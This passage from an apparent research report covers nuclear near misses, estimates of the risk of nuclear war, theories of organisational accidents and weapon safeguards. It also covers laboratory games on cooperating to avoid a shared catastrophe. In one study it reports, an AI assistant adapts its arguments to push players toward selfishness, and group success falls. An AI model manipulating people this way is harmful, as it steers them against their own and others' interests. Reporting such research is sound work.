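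In each of these episodes, a few minutes' delay allowed somebody to object or better information to arrive. The Chatham House report therefore first recommends allowing more time for decisions, through measures such as taking missiles off high alert and storing warheads separately. If an institution had added an hour to each decision, the outcomes would have depended much less on Petrov's instinct and Odom's third call.

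### The dispute over luck

Pelopidas, who co-wrote the Chatham House report, thinks the confidence that leaders have drawn from such escapes is dangerous. In *The unbearable lightness of luck* (2017), he argues that people overestimate how far anyone can control a nuclear crisis, and he examines three failures to learn from past crises. Using unpublished French sources on the Cuban missile crisis, he finds that some causes of overconfidence are particularly acute in France. He later directed a larger EU-funded project that included archival research and interviews worldwide. CORDIS's summary, *The nuclear gamble*, lists the role of luck in preventing nuclear explosions among the project's most significant findings.

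The Chatham House report gives some reasons why people fail to learn from near misses. People forget them because nothing happened. Nuclear establishments tend to treat safety as a matter of culture, which blames individuals and leaves faults in the system unaddressed. Officials have also accepted more danger than the public might expect. In 1955, a US Army office proposed an "acceptable" yearly chance of 1 in 100,000 that a hydrogen bomb would detonate by accident in the United States, and 1 in 125 for atomic bombs.

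The best evidence for Pelopidas's view may be what leaders did not know. Early in the Cuban crisis, President Kennedy and most of his advisers favoured air strikes on the Soviet missiles followed by an invasion. Hellman recounts in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* that they gave little thought to the possibility that Soviet troops in Cuba already had short-range nuclear weapons to repel an invasion. The troops did have such weapons, as Americans learned in 1992. Robert McNamara later said that an invasion force would almost certainly have been attacked with them. Kennedy had kept the crisis secret for a week, which gave him time to turn to a blockade instead. That was good crisis management, but it averted a danger he did not know about.

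The French strategist Bruno Tertrais reviews 37 alleged nuclear crises and 12 technical incidents in *"On the brink"—really?* (2017), and rejects the claim that luck explains why none ended in nuclear use. He finds that the people in charge of the weapons were, with rare exceptions, careful and responsible. He rates how close the incidents came to nuclear use, from not so close to very distant. The historian Francis Gavin suggests in *How Dangerous?* (2020) that there has arguably been no real threat of thermonuclear war since the Cuban crisis.

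NATO's Able Archer exercise of November 1983, which rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons, shows why the evidence does not settle this. Soviet air forces in Eastern Europe went on higher alert, and Moscow told its spies in London to watch for signs of a real attack. A former chief historian of the CIA credits warnings from a double agent, Oleg Gordievsky, with keeping the situation under control. But a general who served on the Soviet General Staff at the time said nobody there expected an immediate strike. Soviet archives have released nothing on how the top leadership reacted, so readers have to choose between these accounts.

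Tertrais and Pelopidas disagree partly about what to call luck. When a cautious officer stops an escalation, Tertrais can count that as the system working, since armed forces select and train people to be careful. Pelopidas can reply that the officer's decision was not what the procedure called for. It would help to know what most other people in the same post would have done, but nobody has tested this. Petrov's caution was close to a dependable safeguard if nine out of ten Soviet duty officers would have doubted a five-missile attack, but the world was lucky if only one in ten would have.

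If each of the 49 episodes on Tertrais's list had carried a 10% chance of nuclear war, the chance of getting through all of them would have been about 0.6%. With a 1% chance each, it would have been about 61%. The typical episode was therefore probably not very close to war, as he argues. But a few episodes could have been much more dangerous than the rest. Four episodes with a 25% chance of war each would all end safely about a third of the time, and even one or two like that are enough to make luck important. Tertrais seems to be right about most alarms, though Pelopidas seems to be right about October 1962.

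### Turning incidents into probabilities

Several researchers have estimated the risk of nuclear war by dividing the path to war into steps. Hellman's 2008 estimate covered only one path, a crisis like the one over Cuba. He multiplied the yearly chance of such a crisis by the chance that it leads somebody to use a nuclear weapon, and by the chance that this grows into a full-scale war. One such crisis in fifty years is a rate of 2% a year. If each of the later steps has a chance of between 10% and 50%, the yearly risk of war from such a crisis is between 0.02% and 0.5%. Simon Beard, who works on human extinction, cites this range in an overview of the estimates.

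Anthony Barrett, Seth Baum and Kelly Hostetler (2013) studied another path, in which American or Russian leaders mistake a false alarm for an attack and launch their own missiles. They used a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of failures that could lead to such a launch, and estimated the rates of false alarms and crises partly from public records of incidents. They used ranges rather than single values because nobody knows how leaders would respond to a convincing false alarm. Beard reports their estimate of the annual probability as between 0.001% and 7%.

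Beard concludes "with some confidence" that the yearly chance of nuclear war is around 0.1%, and possibly much higher, but the estimates do not justify much confidence. The overlap between the two studies' estimates does not confirm either one, because Barrett and colleagues' range is so wide that it would overlap with almost any other, and because the studies measure different paths to war.

In his later chapter, Hellman puts the risk at roughly 1% a year and explains the general method using the Concorde airliner. No passenger had died in a Concorde accident before the crash in 2000. That crash happened in four steps: a tyre burst, a fuel tank ruptured, the fuel caught fire, and the fire brought the aircraft down. Concorde's tyres had failed 10 to 100 times as often as those on slower airliners, and more than a tenth of those failures had pierced a fuel tank. Analysts could have estimated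 the probability of the last two steps from fires on other aircraft and seen the danger in advance.

Nuclear war has no equivalent of a fleet of other aircraft to provide data, so estimates of the later steps depend on judgement. Hellman suggests a chance of about 25% that the crew of B-59 would have fired, reasoning that one of the two officers in the dispute wanted to. Another approach is to assume that Savitsky had decided to fire and needed two others to agree. The chance would again be 25% if each independently had a 50% chance of agreeing. It would be 4% if each had a 20% chance and 64% if each had an 80% chance, and no document could show which of these assumptions is right.

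The same problem affects any estimate for the whole period. The Chatham House list has 13 incidents in 40 years, or about one every three years. Treating them all as equally dangerous is unrealistic, but it shows how much the estimate depends on the assumed chance that an incident leads to war.

| Assumed chance that an incident leads to war | Yearly risk | Chance that all 13 end safely | Chance of war in a century at the same rate of incidents |
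|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.03% | 99% | 3% |
| 1% | 0.3% | 88% | 28% |
| 5% | 1.6% | 51% | 81% |
| 10% | 3.3% | 25% | 97% |

All thirteen incidents ending safely is only about twice as likely in the first row as in the third, yet the yearly risk differs by a factor of 50. The historical record is therefore weak evidence for choosing between the two rows, and the risk estimate depends largely on what an author assumes about escalation.

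The risk is also spread unevenly over time, which a constant yearly figure doesn't show. Hellman thinks the worst month of the Cuban crisis probably accounted for more than a tenth of all the risk since 1955, though it made up only about 0.13% of the time. Kennedy put the odds of war in that crisis between one in three and even. At one in three, the crisis was as dangerous as about 40 years at 1% a year. Kennedy was guessing, and he didn't know about the short-range weapons in Cuba. But if he was even roughly right, an institution that prevents one such crisis may do more good than decades of small improvements to warning systems.

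Kalanyos objects to calculating a probability at all, because doing so treats luck as ordinary risk, even though nobody could have predicted it. This objection, like a similar one from Pelopidas and Egeland, weighs more heavily against estimates of the total risk than against particular safeguards. In every row of the table, halving the number of incidents roughly halves the yearly risk.

### Survivorship bias and secrecy

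If 1,000 worlds each go through 13 incidents with a 10% chance of war each time, about 250 of them avoid war. If the chance is 1%, about 880 do. Historians in every world that avoids war find the same record of 13 alarms, 13 safe endings and many people who stayed calm. Those in the more dangerous worlds could easily conclude that caution and good procedures had protected them. This survivorship bias makes success stories about nuclear safety hard to interpret.

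The bias is only partial for nuclear war, which would probably leave survivors who could record it. The absence of such a war is therefore still some evidence that the risk has been lower. For a catastrophe that would kill everyone, philosophers disagree about whether survival is evidence of safety at all, since nobody would be left to observe the catastrophe.

Even without this bias, we can learn little about the yearly risk from a long run of peaceful years, as with Hellman's coin. Seventy such years would be about 93% likely at a yearly risk of 0.1%, 49% likely at 1% and 3% likely at 5%. This record is evidence against the highest estimates, but it favours 0.1% over 1% by less than two to one. If the risk was low, we cannot tell from the peace alone whether safeguards, cautious people or a shortage of serious crises kept it low. Only the details of particular incidents can help distinguish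 between these explanations.

Governments keep many of those details secret. Andrew Bennett, a political scientist, expects classification to keep the known cases a biased and incomplete sample, and thinks a fuller list could help set a lower limit on the risk. It would set a lower limit on the number of close calls, but the risk also depends on how easily each one could have escalated. Secrecy can also make the risk look higher than it was, because it may conceal a second check that would have stopped Savitsky or corrected Petrov's superiors. Dramatic stories are also more likely to reach the public than dull ones about a technician who spotted a fault.

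Uneven disclosure also distorts comparisons between countries. The United States and Britain have released more records than most, which makes their forces look unusually accident-prone. Lewis and colleagues found no reported Chinese near miss, but they warn against treating that as a sign of safety. They contrast nuclear weapons with airlines, which investigate accidents in depth, publish what they find and act on it to restore public confidence. Governments withhold their assessments of nuclear risk, so outsiders cannot check whether they fixed the faults that caused past false alarms.

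## Studies of organisations that run hazardous technology

Sociologists have long studied organisations such as power stations and airlines to learn why some have disasters and others almost never do. This work produced two rival theories in the 1980s. One implies that even well-run safeguards will eventually fail, and the other that good management can make failures very rare.

### Two theories of accidents

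Charles Perrow developed normal accident theory after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, an American nuclear power station where a small fault grew into a partial meltdown. The theory concerns systems that are both interactively complex and tightly coupled. Interactive complexity means that the parts can affect each other in ways that nobody planned and that operators cannot readily understand. Tight coupling means that steps follow each other quickly and in a fixed order, with little time to stop and think. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so its departments can usually cope with each other's mistakes. When a system is both complex and tightly coupled, small faults can combine faster than anyone can work out what is happening. Perrow concluded that such systems will eventually have a serious accident, whatever their managers do. He called these accidents "normal" because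 they come from the nature of the system, even if they are rare.

High reliability theory began in the mid-1980s, when Todd La Porte and colleagues at Berkeley noticed that some hazardous organisations were doing far better than Perrow's theory suggested they should. *The legacy of the theory of high reliability organizations* (Bourrier, 2011) describes how they studied air traffic control, an electricity company and two US Navy aircraft carriers. Over three years, researchers went to sea for five to ten days at a time and learned jobs on board. A blog post, *High reliability organizations* (2019), lists features that these organisations seemed to share: leaders put safety first, important tasks have backups, staff train constantly and learn from near misses, and the people closest to a problem have the authority to act on it. On the carriers, for example, even the lowest-ranking sailor could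 abort a landing.

### Sagan's test on American nuclear forces

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Scott Sagan tested the two theories against each other using archives that his publisher, Princeton University Press, describes as formerly classified. US nuclear forces were a hard case for the pessimistic theory because they had money, strict discipline and an overwhelming reason to be careful. If any organisation could avoid dangerous failures, they should have.

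Sagan found many more near-accidents than outsiders had known about. *More Will Be Worse*, his later chapter summarising the book, gives several from the Cuban missile crisis. Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, put nuclear warheads on nine of the ten test missiles at a base in California, then launched the tenth on a test flight scheduled before the crisis. Nobody responsible seems to have considered how this might look to Soviet intelligence. On 28 October, the air defence command heard that a missile from Cuba was about to hit Tampa, Florida. Staff discovered the cause, a test tape inserted by a radar operator, only after no explosion followed. A simulated attack also caused the false alarm of 1979, 17 years later.

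The bomber accidents show how a safeguard can become a hazard. Commanders worried that if the early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland went silent, they would not know whether the Soviet Union had destroyed it or the communications link had failed. They installed bomb alarms there, and Strategic Air Command kept a B-52 circling overhead to check. The bomber carried thermonuclear weapons, so if it had crashed and one had exploded, the explosion would have looked like a Soviet attack on the radar. In January 1968 a B-52 did crash near Thule, without a nuclear explosion. The United States ended its airborne alert the next day, according to *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons*, but Sagan found that Strategic Air Command went on planning to fly armed bombers over the base in future crises.

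Sagan added organisational politics to Perrow's theory. Senior officers have a motive to blame an operator, because this protects them and is easier than redesigning a procedure. Operators know this, so they keep quiet about mistakes. During the Cuban missile crisis, officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana rigged their missiles so that they could launch them independently, a serious breach of the safety rules. When investigators came, somebody altered the evidence. Military commands did not change the procedures behind such incidents, and they repeated many of the same risky operations during the nuclear alert of October 1973.

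### When backups fail together

The two theories disagree most directly about backups. Backups help less if a single cause can disable all of them at once, as with the hard drives in Eubanks's example. If three safety devices each fail once in 100 times and their failures are independent, all three will fail together once in a million times. But if a shared cause disables all of them once in 1,000 times, adding more such devices cannot bring the failure rate below that. Engineers call failures from a shared cause common-mode failures. At the Fukushima nuclear plant in 2011, a single tsunami knocked out almost all the backup generators.

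Backups can also change how people behave. After the attacks of September 2001, when experts were calling for more guards at American nuclear sites, Sagan argued in *Problem of Redundancy Problem* that more guards might make the sites less secure. An extra guard could be a thief, guards may become less watchful if each relies on the others, and managers may take more risks because they feel protected. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated adding guards to a simple security system, and the results supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses. In a real case in 2007, a US Air Force crew mistakenly loaded six nuclear-armed cruise missiles onto a B-52, which flew them from North Dakota to Louisiana. Several groups should have checked the missiles along the way, but nobody noticed the mistake for about a day and a half.

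Sagan's argument applies to backups added without thought, and does not show that backups are useless. Separate radars exposed the false alarm of 1979 because they did not share the first system's fault.

### The reply from the high reliability researchers

La Porte answered Sagan in *A Strawman Speaks Up* (1994). He denied that the two theories were rivals and presented his group's work as a follow-up to Perrow's. The group had never claimed that accidents were impossible. One member, Gene Rochlin, thought "reliability-seeking" would have been a better label, since "high reliability" suggested that they had measured the organisations against an absolute standard. Schulman (2021), another member, writes that the possibility of error has been a major organising principle in the effort to achieve high reliability.

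Perrow was not persuaded. He suspected, as Bourrier recounts, that the researchers had grown too close to the people they were studying. The two sides' methods also led them toward different conclusions. Perrow and Sagan worked largely from documents written after something had gone wrong, while the Berkeley group spent much of its time observing ordinary days when nothing went wrong.

*Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) criticises both Perrow's theory and the high reliability studies. Perrow's classification puts aircraft and nuclear weapons among the most accident-prone systems and manufacturing among the least, yet airlines have very few accidents and many chemical plants have a lot. The high reliability researchers chose organisations that already had good records, so they could not show that the practices they saw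 were the cause. They also studied aircraft carriers in peacetime, when captains could delay flights in bad weather with few consequences, whereas in wartime captains have other priorities.

Leveson and colleagues also distinguish reliability from safety. The Mars Polar Lander crashed although every part did what its designers had specified. Its legs produced a brief, expected signal as they unfolded, which the software treated as a landing, so it shut down the engines. The problem is more acute for nuclear forces, because a missile that launches whenever it is ordered to is perfectly reliable even when the order is a mistake.

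They note that Sagan's near misses can support either theory, because they can be read as evidence that disaster came close or that the defences worked. Pelopidas and Tertrais disagree about luck in much the same way. The prediction that an accident will happen "sooner or later" is also hard to test without a rate, since a century without an accidental nuclear war would be compatible with both theories. Sagan's evidence is strongest for the narrower claim that the armed forces were poor at learning from their own mistakes. Outsiders sometimes had to force improvements on them. In the 1950s, civilian analysts at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, found that Strategic Air Command's plans left its bombers exposed at overseas bases. The command resisted, and changed its plans only after the analysts had appealed to its superiors.

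Coupling depends partly on design, so Perrow's conclusion can be avoided. Air traffic control is safe largely because its designers made it loosely coupled, dividing the sky into sectors and keeping aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct a mistake. Sagan's advice for nuclear weapons follows the same principle. He suggests that Russia and the United States imitate some newer nuclear states by keeping very small arsenals, storing warheads away from missiles and aircraft, and putting civilians in charge of the warheads.

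### Locks, keys and second officers

Engineers and commanders have built several safeguards into nuclear weapons and the rules for handling them. Each deals with a different danger.

| Safeguard | How it works | What it helps prevent | What it does not prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-person rule | Two trained people must be present or act together | Tampering or a launch by one person | Two people acting on the same false information |
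| Coded lock | The weapon stays disabled until somebody enters a code that higher command controls | Use by thieves, rebels or a crew without orders | A mistaken order from those who control the code |
| Arming sensors | The weapon arms only after it senses the conditions of real use, such as a missile's acceleration | A nuclear explosion in a crash or fire | A deliberate launch after a false alarm |
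| Separate storage | Staff keep warheads away from missiles and aircraft | A hasty launch | Theft or accidents while staff move the warheads |

The two-person rule is powerful when people fail independently. If one officer in 10,000 would attempt an unauthorised launch, the chance that both officers in a random pair would do so is one in 100 million. But two officers who receive the same false warning, or who have spent weeks in the same hot submarine, may well make the same mistake. None of the first three safeguards would have helped much if Soviet leaders had believed the false alarm of 1983.

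Older safety devices were also less dependable than today's. In January 1961 a B-52 broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs. A government safety engineer later concluded that one simple switch had prevented a major catastrophe for the United States. The switch was a designed safeguard and it worked, but several other safeguards on the same bomb had failed.

Locks can conflict with the purpose of the weapons. Political leaders want nuclear forces that will always fire on command, even after a devastating attack, and will never fire otherwise. Sagan calls this an impossible demand in a passage that Milan reproduces in *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*. Sagan adds that the armed forces did worse at meeting it than people knew, but better than anyone should have expected. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, said that Strategic Air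 Command had set the codes on its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros so that the locks would not delay a launch. The Air Force has denied this.

A leader who fears sudden death may also give up central control altogether. Before the 1991 Gulf War, Saddam Hussein authorised commanders to fire chemical and biological weapons at Israel if they believed Baghdad had suffered a nuclear attack. During the war, American bombs set off an ammunition store near Basra, and the explosion was so large that Soviet and Israeli officials asked Washington about it. An Iraqi commander who had lost contact with Baghdad could have mistaken a similar blast there for a nuclear attack.

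### Airlines, operating theatres and reactors

Commercial aviation is the best evidence that organisations can make a dangerous technology much safer. Arnold Barnett of MIT has calculated that the worldwide risk of death per passenger boarding fell 39-fold, from about one in 350,000 in 1968–1977 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–2022. Better engines, navigation and training all contributed, so incident reporting explains only part of the improvement, but a crash in December 1974 shows why it matters. A TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach and narrowly missed the same high ground. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no good way to warn pilots at other airlines.

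In 1976, the United States set up a national reporting system for aviation safety. Pilots send their reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA removes the names and circulates the lessons, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that pilots report promptly. The scheme gives people who make mistakes a reason to admit them, which addresses the problem Sagan found in the armed forces.

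Anaesthetists used a similar approach. In 1978 Jeffrey Cooper and colleagues in Boston published a study of 359 preventable incidents that anaesthetists had described to them. Most involved human error, such as a disconnected breathing tube or the wrong syringe. Hospitals later adopted monitors that detect a lack of oxygen, and equipment makers designed connectors that do not fit the wrong gas supply. *To Err Is Human*, a 1999 report by the US Institute of Medicine, estimated that deaths from anaesthesia had fallen from two in 10,000 operations to about one in 200,000 or 300,000. Robert Lagasse disputed this in 2002, estimating the rate at about one in 13,000. Studies cover different patients and use different criteria for which deaths the anaesthetic caused, so the size of the improvement is uncertain even in a field with millions of operations a year.

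Nuclear power companies had far fewer accidents to learn from. The one at Three Mile Island also had a precursor, in 1977, when a valve stuck open at a similar plant in Ohio and operators misunderstood the problem and cut back the emergency cooling. They recovered in time, but the operators in Pennsylvania did not learn of the lesson and made the same mistake 18 months later. American companies then founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in 1979. It shares incident reports and inspects each plant with teams that include staff from other plants. Its grades go to company chiefs and affect insurance costs, so a badly run plant faces pressure from its peers, who know that another meltdown anywhere could ruin them all. After Chernobyl, operators founded a similar international body, the World Association of Nuclear Operators, in 1989.

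It is hard to tell how much these bodies have reduced the risk of meltdowns. The world's power reactors had run for roughly 5,000 reactor-years by 1989, with two major accidents, and have run for roughly 15,000 since, with one, at Fukushima, so the rate per reactor-year has fallen to about a sixth of its earlier level. But if the risk had stayed constant, there would still have been about a 16% chance that at most one of the three accidents happened after 1989. Fukushima's operator was also a member of the world association, so peer inspection did not ensure that the plant could withstand a large tsunami.

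### Learning without disasters

Bennett credits the study of incidents with considerable success in aviation and anaesthesia, and explains that these fields have enough accidents and near misses to study and few people trying to cause a disaster. Nuclear weapons offer few known cases. Governments keep information about them secret partly to avoid embarrassment, but also because publishing a fault in a warning system may help an enemy exploit it. Enemies also adapt to safeguards, unlike the physical hazards of flying and anaesthesia.

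Stable technology helps too. The organisations the Berkeley group studied understood their equipment almost completely and changed it slowly. Schulman uses the COVID-19 pandemic to argue that some fields are so uncertain that reliability may not make sense as a standard. Each engineered pathogen could be a new problem, with no earlier incidents to learn from.

Governments could still adopt some of these methods. They could let missile crews report mistakes in confidence to an office outside their chain of command, and some could share lessons with allies. But reforms within one country cannot remove a danger that arises between rivals. The 1962 test launch from California went as planned, and the danger, as with the Norwegian rocket in 1995, was that officers in another country would misread it. Reducing that kind of risk requires an arrangement that covers both sides, such as a shared rule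 on giving notice of launches and a dependable way of delivering that notice.

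## Laboratory experiments on preventing a shared disaster

Under an agreement between rivals, each side is expected to contribute to safety that benefits everyone, including those who contribute nothing. Researchers can rarely tell from history what the same countries would have done under a different rule. But they can test rules in a laboratory by having small groups play games for real money and giving only some groups a particular rule.

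### Paying into a common fund

The biologist Manfred Milinski and colleagues introduced the collective-risk game in *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (2008). A later study, *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, restates the rules. Six players each received €40 and, in each of ten rounds, put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund reached €120, everyone kept what they had left, and the fund paid for a newspaper advertisement about climate change. If it fell short, a random draw decided whether they all lost the rest of their money.

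Milinski and colleagues varied the chance that players would lose everything, and tested ten groups at each level of risk. Paying a fair share of €2 a round left a player with €20 for certain.

| Chance of loss if the group misses the target | Average earnings if nobody pays | Earnings if everyone pays a fair share | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €4 | €20 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
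| 10% | €36 | €20 | 0 of 10 |

The failures at 10% were reasonable, since players expected to earn more by keeping their money. At 90% they all had far more to gain from success, yet half the groups failed, mostly by a small margin. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) explain in *Cooperation Without Adaptation* why the game is hard even at 90%. If nobody else is paying, one player's contribution is wasted. And whether or not the group succeeds, whoever pays less can expect to end up with more than the others, so each player is tempted to pay less and let somebody else make up the difference.

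The bottom row is worrying for global catastrophic risks because the chance of disaster in any one year is usually small, and a government that budgets one year at a time may overlook how the risk adds up. A treaty that commits countries for decades might lead them to consider the total risk, but Milinski's game did not test that.

Adding a rare disaster to a game does not seem to make people more generous. Bilancini, Boncinelli and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperation is unaffected by the threat of severe adverse events*, added a slight chance of a severe loss to a game with large groups, and people gave about as much as before. Smaller disasters do not necessarily serve as a warning either. In *Climate extreme events and climate change are enforced by extortionate freeriders*, some groups of six faced costly weather events on the way to the final target. Many suffered losses, but they reached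 the target no more often than groups that had faced none. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes that near misses alone will persuade governments to act.

### When nobody knows where the danger starts

Milinski's players knew how much they needed to raise. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), the economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg compared this with a more realistic case, in which the threshold is uncertain. Groups of ten made non-binding pledges and could then contribute chips to avoid a catastrophe. Some groups knew that 150 chips would be enough, while others knew only that the threshold was between 100 and 200, with every number equally likely.

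Most groups that knew the threshold avoided the catastrophe. When the threshold was uncertain, contributions collapsed and catastrophe was almost certain. Uncertainty about how bad the catastrophe would be made little difference.

The contrast arises because players can have a stronger financial incentive to contribute when they know the threshold. Suppose that the catastrophe costs each player €15 and that a group has already contributed 100 chips. If the threshold is known to be 150 and the others are sure to supply all but the last few chips, a player who withholds those few loses €15 and would do better to contribute them. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 100 to 200, one more chip lowers the chance of catastrophe by only one percentage point, which is worth 15 cents to the contributor and €1.50 to the group. If the chip costs €1, the group gains but the contributor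 loses.

Better science could help by narrowing the range where the threshold might lie. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (2025) tested this with 240 people in groups of six. A warning that located the threshold to within 10% encouraged cooperation, although groups still did not reliably avoid the catastrophe. A warning accurate only to within 30% did not help. Many catastrophic risks are much less well understood; for example, nobody knows how many nuclear alarms, or laboratories working with dangerous pathogens, would be too many.

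### A resource passed from one generation to the next

In those games, the people who contributed were also the people who stood to lose. In *Cooperating with the future*, Hauser, Rand and colleagues (2014) designed a game in which the harm falls on later players. Each "generation" is five people who share a pool of 100 units, from which each person may take up to 20. If they take 50 or fewer in total, the pool refills for the next generation, but if they take more, it stays empty for good. After each generation, the game has an 80% chance of continuing with a new one. Players were American online workers, who received $0.50 for taking part and up to $1 more depending on what they took.

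Hauser and colleagues started 20 pools under each rule. When people chose freely, 68% took no more than a fair share of 10 units. Even so, only four of the 18 pools that went on to a second generation were still full, and none was full by the fourth generation.

In one of their real groups, the members took 5, 10, 10, 10 and 20 units, for a total of 55. Four of the five took the fair share of 10 or less, but the fifth took the maximum, which was enough to ruin the pool.

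Under the voting rule, each person proposed an amount, and everybody then received the median, which is the middle of the five proposals in order of size. The median of 5, 10, 10, 10 and 20 is 10, so a group with the same five preferences would have taken 50 units and saved the pool. In a real voting group, the proposals were 7, 10, 10, 10 and 20, and the group took 50 units instead of the 57 it would have taken without the rule. All 20 pools under this rule stayed full until their games ended.

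The vote worked partly because it required restraint from only a majority of the group. If 68% of people show restraint and groups form at random, the chance that all five members do so is about 15%, whereas the chance that at least three do is about 81%. The vote also led more people to show restraint, probably because nobody had to fear being the only one to make a sacrifice. The share proposing 10 units or fewer rose to 88%, which raises the chance of a restrained majority to about 99%.

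Selfish players had no financial reason to vote for restraint, since only later generations would benefit, so the rule depended on most people caring about strangers. Hauser and colleagues also tried four harder versions, with a lower limit on what a generation could take or a smaller chance that another generation would follow. Voting still left the pool full in 71% to 94% of generations. They also found that more democratic countries have more sustainable energy policies, but this is much weaker evidence because those countries differ in many other ways.

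A binding vote can also do harm. If three people want 12 units each and the other two are willing to take nothing, the group uses 36 units under free choice and the pool survives. The median is 12, so a vote would give all five people 12 units, which uses 60 and ruins the pool. Holding everyone to the same amount stops a few people from taking too much, but it also prevents a few from taking less to make up for the rest.

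Voting may even help with the problem that Barrett and Dannenberg found. Balmford, Marino and Hauser (2023) report in *Voting Sustains Intergenerational Cooperation, Even When the Tipping Point Threshold is Ambiguous* that voting protected the resource when players were unsure how much they could safely take.

### When the vote binds only some players

Hauser and colleagues then let three of the five players vote, and the result bound only those three. The other two took what they liked and did not learn the result. In one group, the voters proposed 4, 10 and 10, so each received 10. One non-voter took 20 and the other took 6, for a total of 56. The group lost the pool even though four of its five players had taken no more than a fair share.

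| Rule | Pools still full after the first generation | Share of all generations that left a full pool |
|---|---|---|
| Free choice | 20% | 6% |
| Vote binding three of five | 70% | 32% |
| Vote binding everyone | 100% | 100% |

Partial voting clearly worked better than no voting at first, but its failures accumulated. If a pool has a 70% chance of surviving each generation, it has less than a 3% chance of lasting ten. In simulations using players' real choices, 1.5% of pools were still full after 15 generations with partial voting, compared with 84% when the vote bound everyone.

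Hauser and colleagues compare partial voting to the Kyoto Protocol, a climate treaty that the United States signed but never ratified. Members of such a treaty can try to compensate for the countries outside it, but they soon have to give up a lot. If both outsiders in the game took 20 units, the three voters would have to limit themselves to 3 each. Compensation may be impossible with nuclear weapons, since no nuclear-armed state has joined the 2017 treaty that bans them and its members have no warheads to give up.

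The comparison is too pessimistic in one respect, because the outsiders in the game never learned what the voters had decided and the voters could not influence them. Governments can see what a treaty's members are doing, and members can offer benefits for joining or penalize those that stay out. A treaty can also grow to include every country, as the ozone agreement did.

### Contemporaries may be the main obstacle

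A newer experiment suggests that conflict within a generation, rather than too little concern for the future, may explain the ruined pools. In *Intragenerational conflict undermines cooperation with the future*, Bayle, Pinçon and colleagues (2026) ran a similar game at public science events in Montpellier, with a pool of 60 units and a safe limit of 30. Each generation was a single person in one version and three people in the other. The three could each take up to 20 units and could not talk to one another. Nobody could earn more than €9 in either version.

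Of the people who decided alone for the first generation, 97.8% left enough for the next, but only 69.9% of the members of groups of three kept to their fair share. From these rates and those for later generations, Bayle and colleagues estimate that the resource would last an average of 4.7 generations out of five with one decision-maker and 1.7 with three. Groups of three did somewhat better than this estimate in simulations based on the amounts people actually took, because some took much less than their fair share.

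This changes how we should read Hauser's result. Most people were willing to give up money for strangers who would come later, but fewer did so when they had to rely on others to do the same. Pessimism about the others is a plausible reason, though Bayle and colleagues did not ask players what they expected others to do. The players were also visitors to a science festival, who may care more about the environment than most people. The result is also a poor argument for giving one ruler control of a dangerous technology, since a ruler may have much more than €9 to gain from misusing it.

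The Max Planck Society's *People don't put a high value on climate protection* describes a later experiment by Milinski's team in which players cooperated less when they had to wait several weeks for the reward, and even less when the benefit went to future generations. Those players also had to rely on one another, so they faced both a delayed benefit and uncertainty about whether others would cooperate. If Bayle and colleagues are right, an agreement that reassures today's governments that the others will cooperate could protect later generations even if nobody becomes more far-sighted.

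### Persuasion compared with rules

Persuading people to cooperate would be easier than binding them, but the effect may not last. In *AI Persuasive Framing in Collective Dilemmas*, Møller, Galdeman and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,283 people for a five-round game in groups of about five. Each player received ten tokens a round, and the group had to contribute an average of six per player. If it fell short, there was an 80% chance that everyone lost that round's earnings. In some groups, an AI assistant talked to each player before the final decision and encouraged them to give either more or less.

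Groups without any intervention met the target in 75% of rounds. Groups with an assistant that urged cooperation met it in about 85%, but most of the benefit came in the first round and soon faded. When the assistant encouraged selfishness and adapted its arguments to the player, the success rate fell to 41%, and the harm lasted throughout the game. Hauser's vote avoided this weakness because the other players could still outvote anyone who had been persuaded to be selfish.

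Huynh and colleagues had AI models play Milinski's game. Four of the five models paid roughly a fair share at every level of risk above zero, and four also paid when there was no risk and therefore no reason to pay. Groups of identical models therefore looked cooperative but responded little to the risk. When different models played together, one model that stopped paying in the last round could make the group fail if the others had paid only their fair share, while groups that had paid more than necessary could absorb the loss. A treaty whose members promise only the bare minimum could likewise fail if one of them stopped contributing.

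### Who enforces the rule?

Hauser and colleagues randomly assigned people to the different rules, and in every version a selfish player did best by asking for as much as possible. The difference in outcomes is therefore good evidence that a rule can protect a shared resource without first making people less selfish or changing what they stand to gain.

The players had trivial sums at stake compared with what governments could lose. Hauser and colleagues point to studies in which online workers were about as generous as people playing for roughly ten times as much in a laboratory, but how people behave with even ten dollars at stake is weak evidence of how a government would behave if it feared losing a war. Their players also could not threaten each other, whereas nuclear rivals sometimes use the danger of a shared disaster to coerce each other. These experiments therefore fit climate change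 or pandemic preparedness better than a nuclear crisis.

The laboratory differs most from international politics in enforcement. The experimenters applied the median to everyone, so nobody could hide what they took or leave the agreement, and a later generation could not vote to abolish voting. Countries can do all of these things, so the experiment shows what a perfectly enforced rule would achieve but not whether countries would create or keep one.

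Results are weaker when players must enforce cooperation themselves. In *The effects of contemporaneous peer punishment on cooperation with the future*, Lohse and Waichman (2020) let members of a generation punish each other in a game like Hauser's. Groups without punishment seldom reached the target, and punishment only partly sustained cooperation over several generations. According to *A new electoral bottom-up model of institutional governance* (2025), sanctioning bodies in earlier computer models of the collective-risk game helped when players created them locally, but a single global body made little difference to how cooperation varied with risk.

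## Statistics on how long institutions last and whether treaties work

Political scientists have used two centuries of records to estimate how long international organisations last before the governments that founded them abandon or replace them. Others have tried to measure whether treaties change what governments do, which is harder.

### How often international organisations end

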